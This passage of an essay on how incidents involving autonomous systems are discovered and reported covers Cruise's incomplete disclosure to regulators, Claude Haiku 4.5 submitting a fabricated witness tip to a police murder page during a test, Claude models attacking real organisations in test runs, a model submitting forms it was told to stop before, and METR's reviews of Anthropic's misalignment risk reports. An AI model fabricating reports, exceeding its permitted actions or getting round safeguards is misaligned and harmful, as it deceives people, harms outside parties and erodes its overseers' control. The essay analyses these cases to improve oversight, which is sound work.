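Cruise met regulators the next day and played them a video of the crash. California's DMV said afterwards that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had meant to show the whole video, but a poor internet connection probably prevented this. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out too.

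The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and, in a separate criminal case, a $500,000 fine for a false report.

The regulator in this case had real power, but for 11 days it lacked the most important fact. United Nations rules that require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report problems also depend on honest reporting. Penalties for incomplete reports help, as does a second source of information, such as the other agency in this case. The regulator could also demand the car's original data instead of a presentation by the company.

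### A false tip from an AI agent

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one incident it describes, the company told Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip there from an invented witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect. The police website's email system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

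Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October, 9 days later. The police had not known about the tip. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Users of SLEEC rules would call this insufficiency, since the model could follow the instructions and still do harm. In another test, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An extra rule might have prevented the tip, but the second test shows that a rule alone may not be enough.

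Anthropic responded to both kinds of failure. It ended the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step to future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. Without access, a model cannot submit a real form, however it interprets its instructions. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but this doesn't show how well they would stop a new kind of mistake.

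A retest after earlier incidents gives better evidence. Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests that mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic later ran two newer models in a simulated copy of one of these tests. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at rates the company found concerning. They also stated each time that the setting was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

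### A reviewer that cannot punish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, comes close to being a forum for Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report's evidence was strong enough to rule out misaligned models with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

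METR could question and judge Anthropic, but it could not fine the company or stop a release. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer is in a weak position if it needs permission to publish from the organization it reviews, even if that organization always gives it.

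Anthropic changed these terms for later reviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access to internal tools and systems and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

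Bovens allows somebody other than the forum to impose the consequences, so METR could still be part of a closed loop if a government or customers acted on its findings, though no law obliges them to. METR's reviews have at least affected documents. After METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic sent it a revised version within three weeks. A better report informs later decisions but does not itself change how the company trains or releases a model.

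### The four cases compared

The table compares how long discovery took, who found out and which layer changed.

| Case | Time to discovery | Who found out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's violations after the software updates | Less than three weeks for the school district; NHTSA opened its inquiry 354 days after the fix | The district, then regulators | Technical layer: further changes to the cars' behaviour |
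| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | The company knew by the next day; the DMV had the full video after 11 days | The company, then regulators | Technical layer: software. Governance layer: the DMV suspended the permits |
| Claude's false tip | 72 days for the company, 81 for the police | The company, then the police and the public | Socio-technical layer: test procedures. Technical layer: access, blocking tools and training |
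| METR's review of misalignment risk | About three months after the date of the assessed risk | METR, then the public | No known change to a rule |

METR assessed a risk rather than an incident, so its time is only roughly comparable. In the Waymo case, outsiders could see the violations without waiting for the company. The police could not spot the false tip themselves, because the only sign of it was one message in a spam folder.

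Most of the known changes affected machines or company procedures. That is appropriate when the public norm was sound, as with the duty to stop for school buses. The DMV's suspension used a power it already had. California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet without suspending the whole permit. The Cruise case may have contributed to that change, but other incidents had also occurred by then.

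### Incidents that nobody finds

These cases cannot show how often findings change the rules, because we know only of those that someone discovered and disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching for the cybersecurity incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a later, wider search that brought the total to four, or one for every 120 million transcripts. The rates differ mainly because the first search covered only runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The fourth incident happened in January but became public only in September.

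Publicity also distorts how important incidents appear. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, links 16 reports to its entry about a Claude model that compromised one company's systems, but only one to its entry about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors. Ranking incidents by number of reports would wrongly place the Claude entry above the chatbot entry.

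Known cases also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose people discover half of all faults after one month and the other half after 20 months. A researcher who studies faults introduced in the past year will find only the first half and report an average delay of one month, when the true average is 10.5. Faults that companies quietly correct before they cause harm seldom make the news, which tends to make detection look slower.

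Two independent sources can help researchers estimate what both have missed. Suppose cameras on school buses record 20 violations, a company's own logs reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. If the sources are independent, the estimated total is:

20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The two sources together found 38 different violations, so about 12 remain undetected. If both tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, the true number of undetected violations is higher.

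To find out whether findings change the rules, regulators could keep a register of all findings, including those from routine audits. Each entry would record who discovered the event and the dates it happened, was discovered and was reported to a forum. It would also record which requirement or norm changed as a result, or why none did. Researchers could then calculate the share of findings that led to a change and the typical delay.

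The register would also need to record how many times the fault could have recurred, such as the number of encounters with stopped school buses. If a fleet has no violations in n independent and fully recorded encounters, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/n. After 30,000 encounters without a violation, a regulator could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Waymo has spoken of thousands of school bus encounters a week, so it could collect that much evidence within a school year, but somebody outside the company would need to be able to check the recordings.
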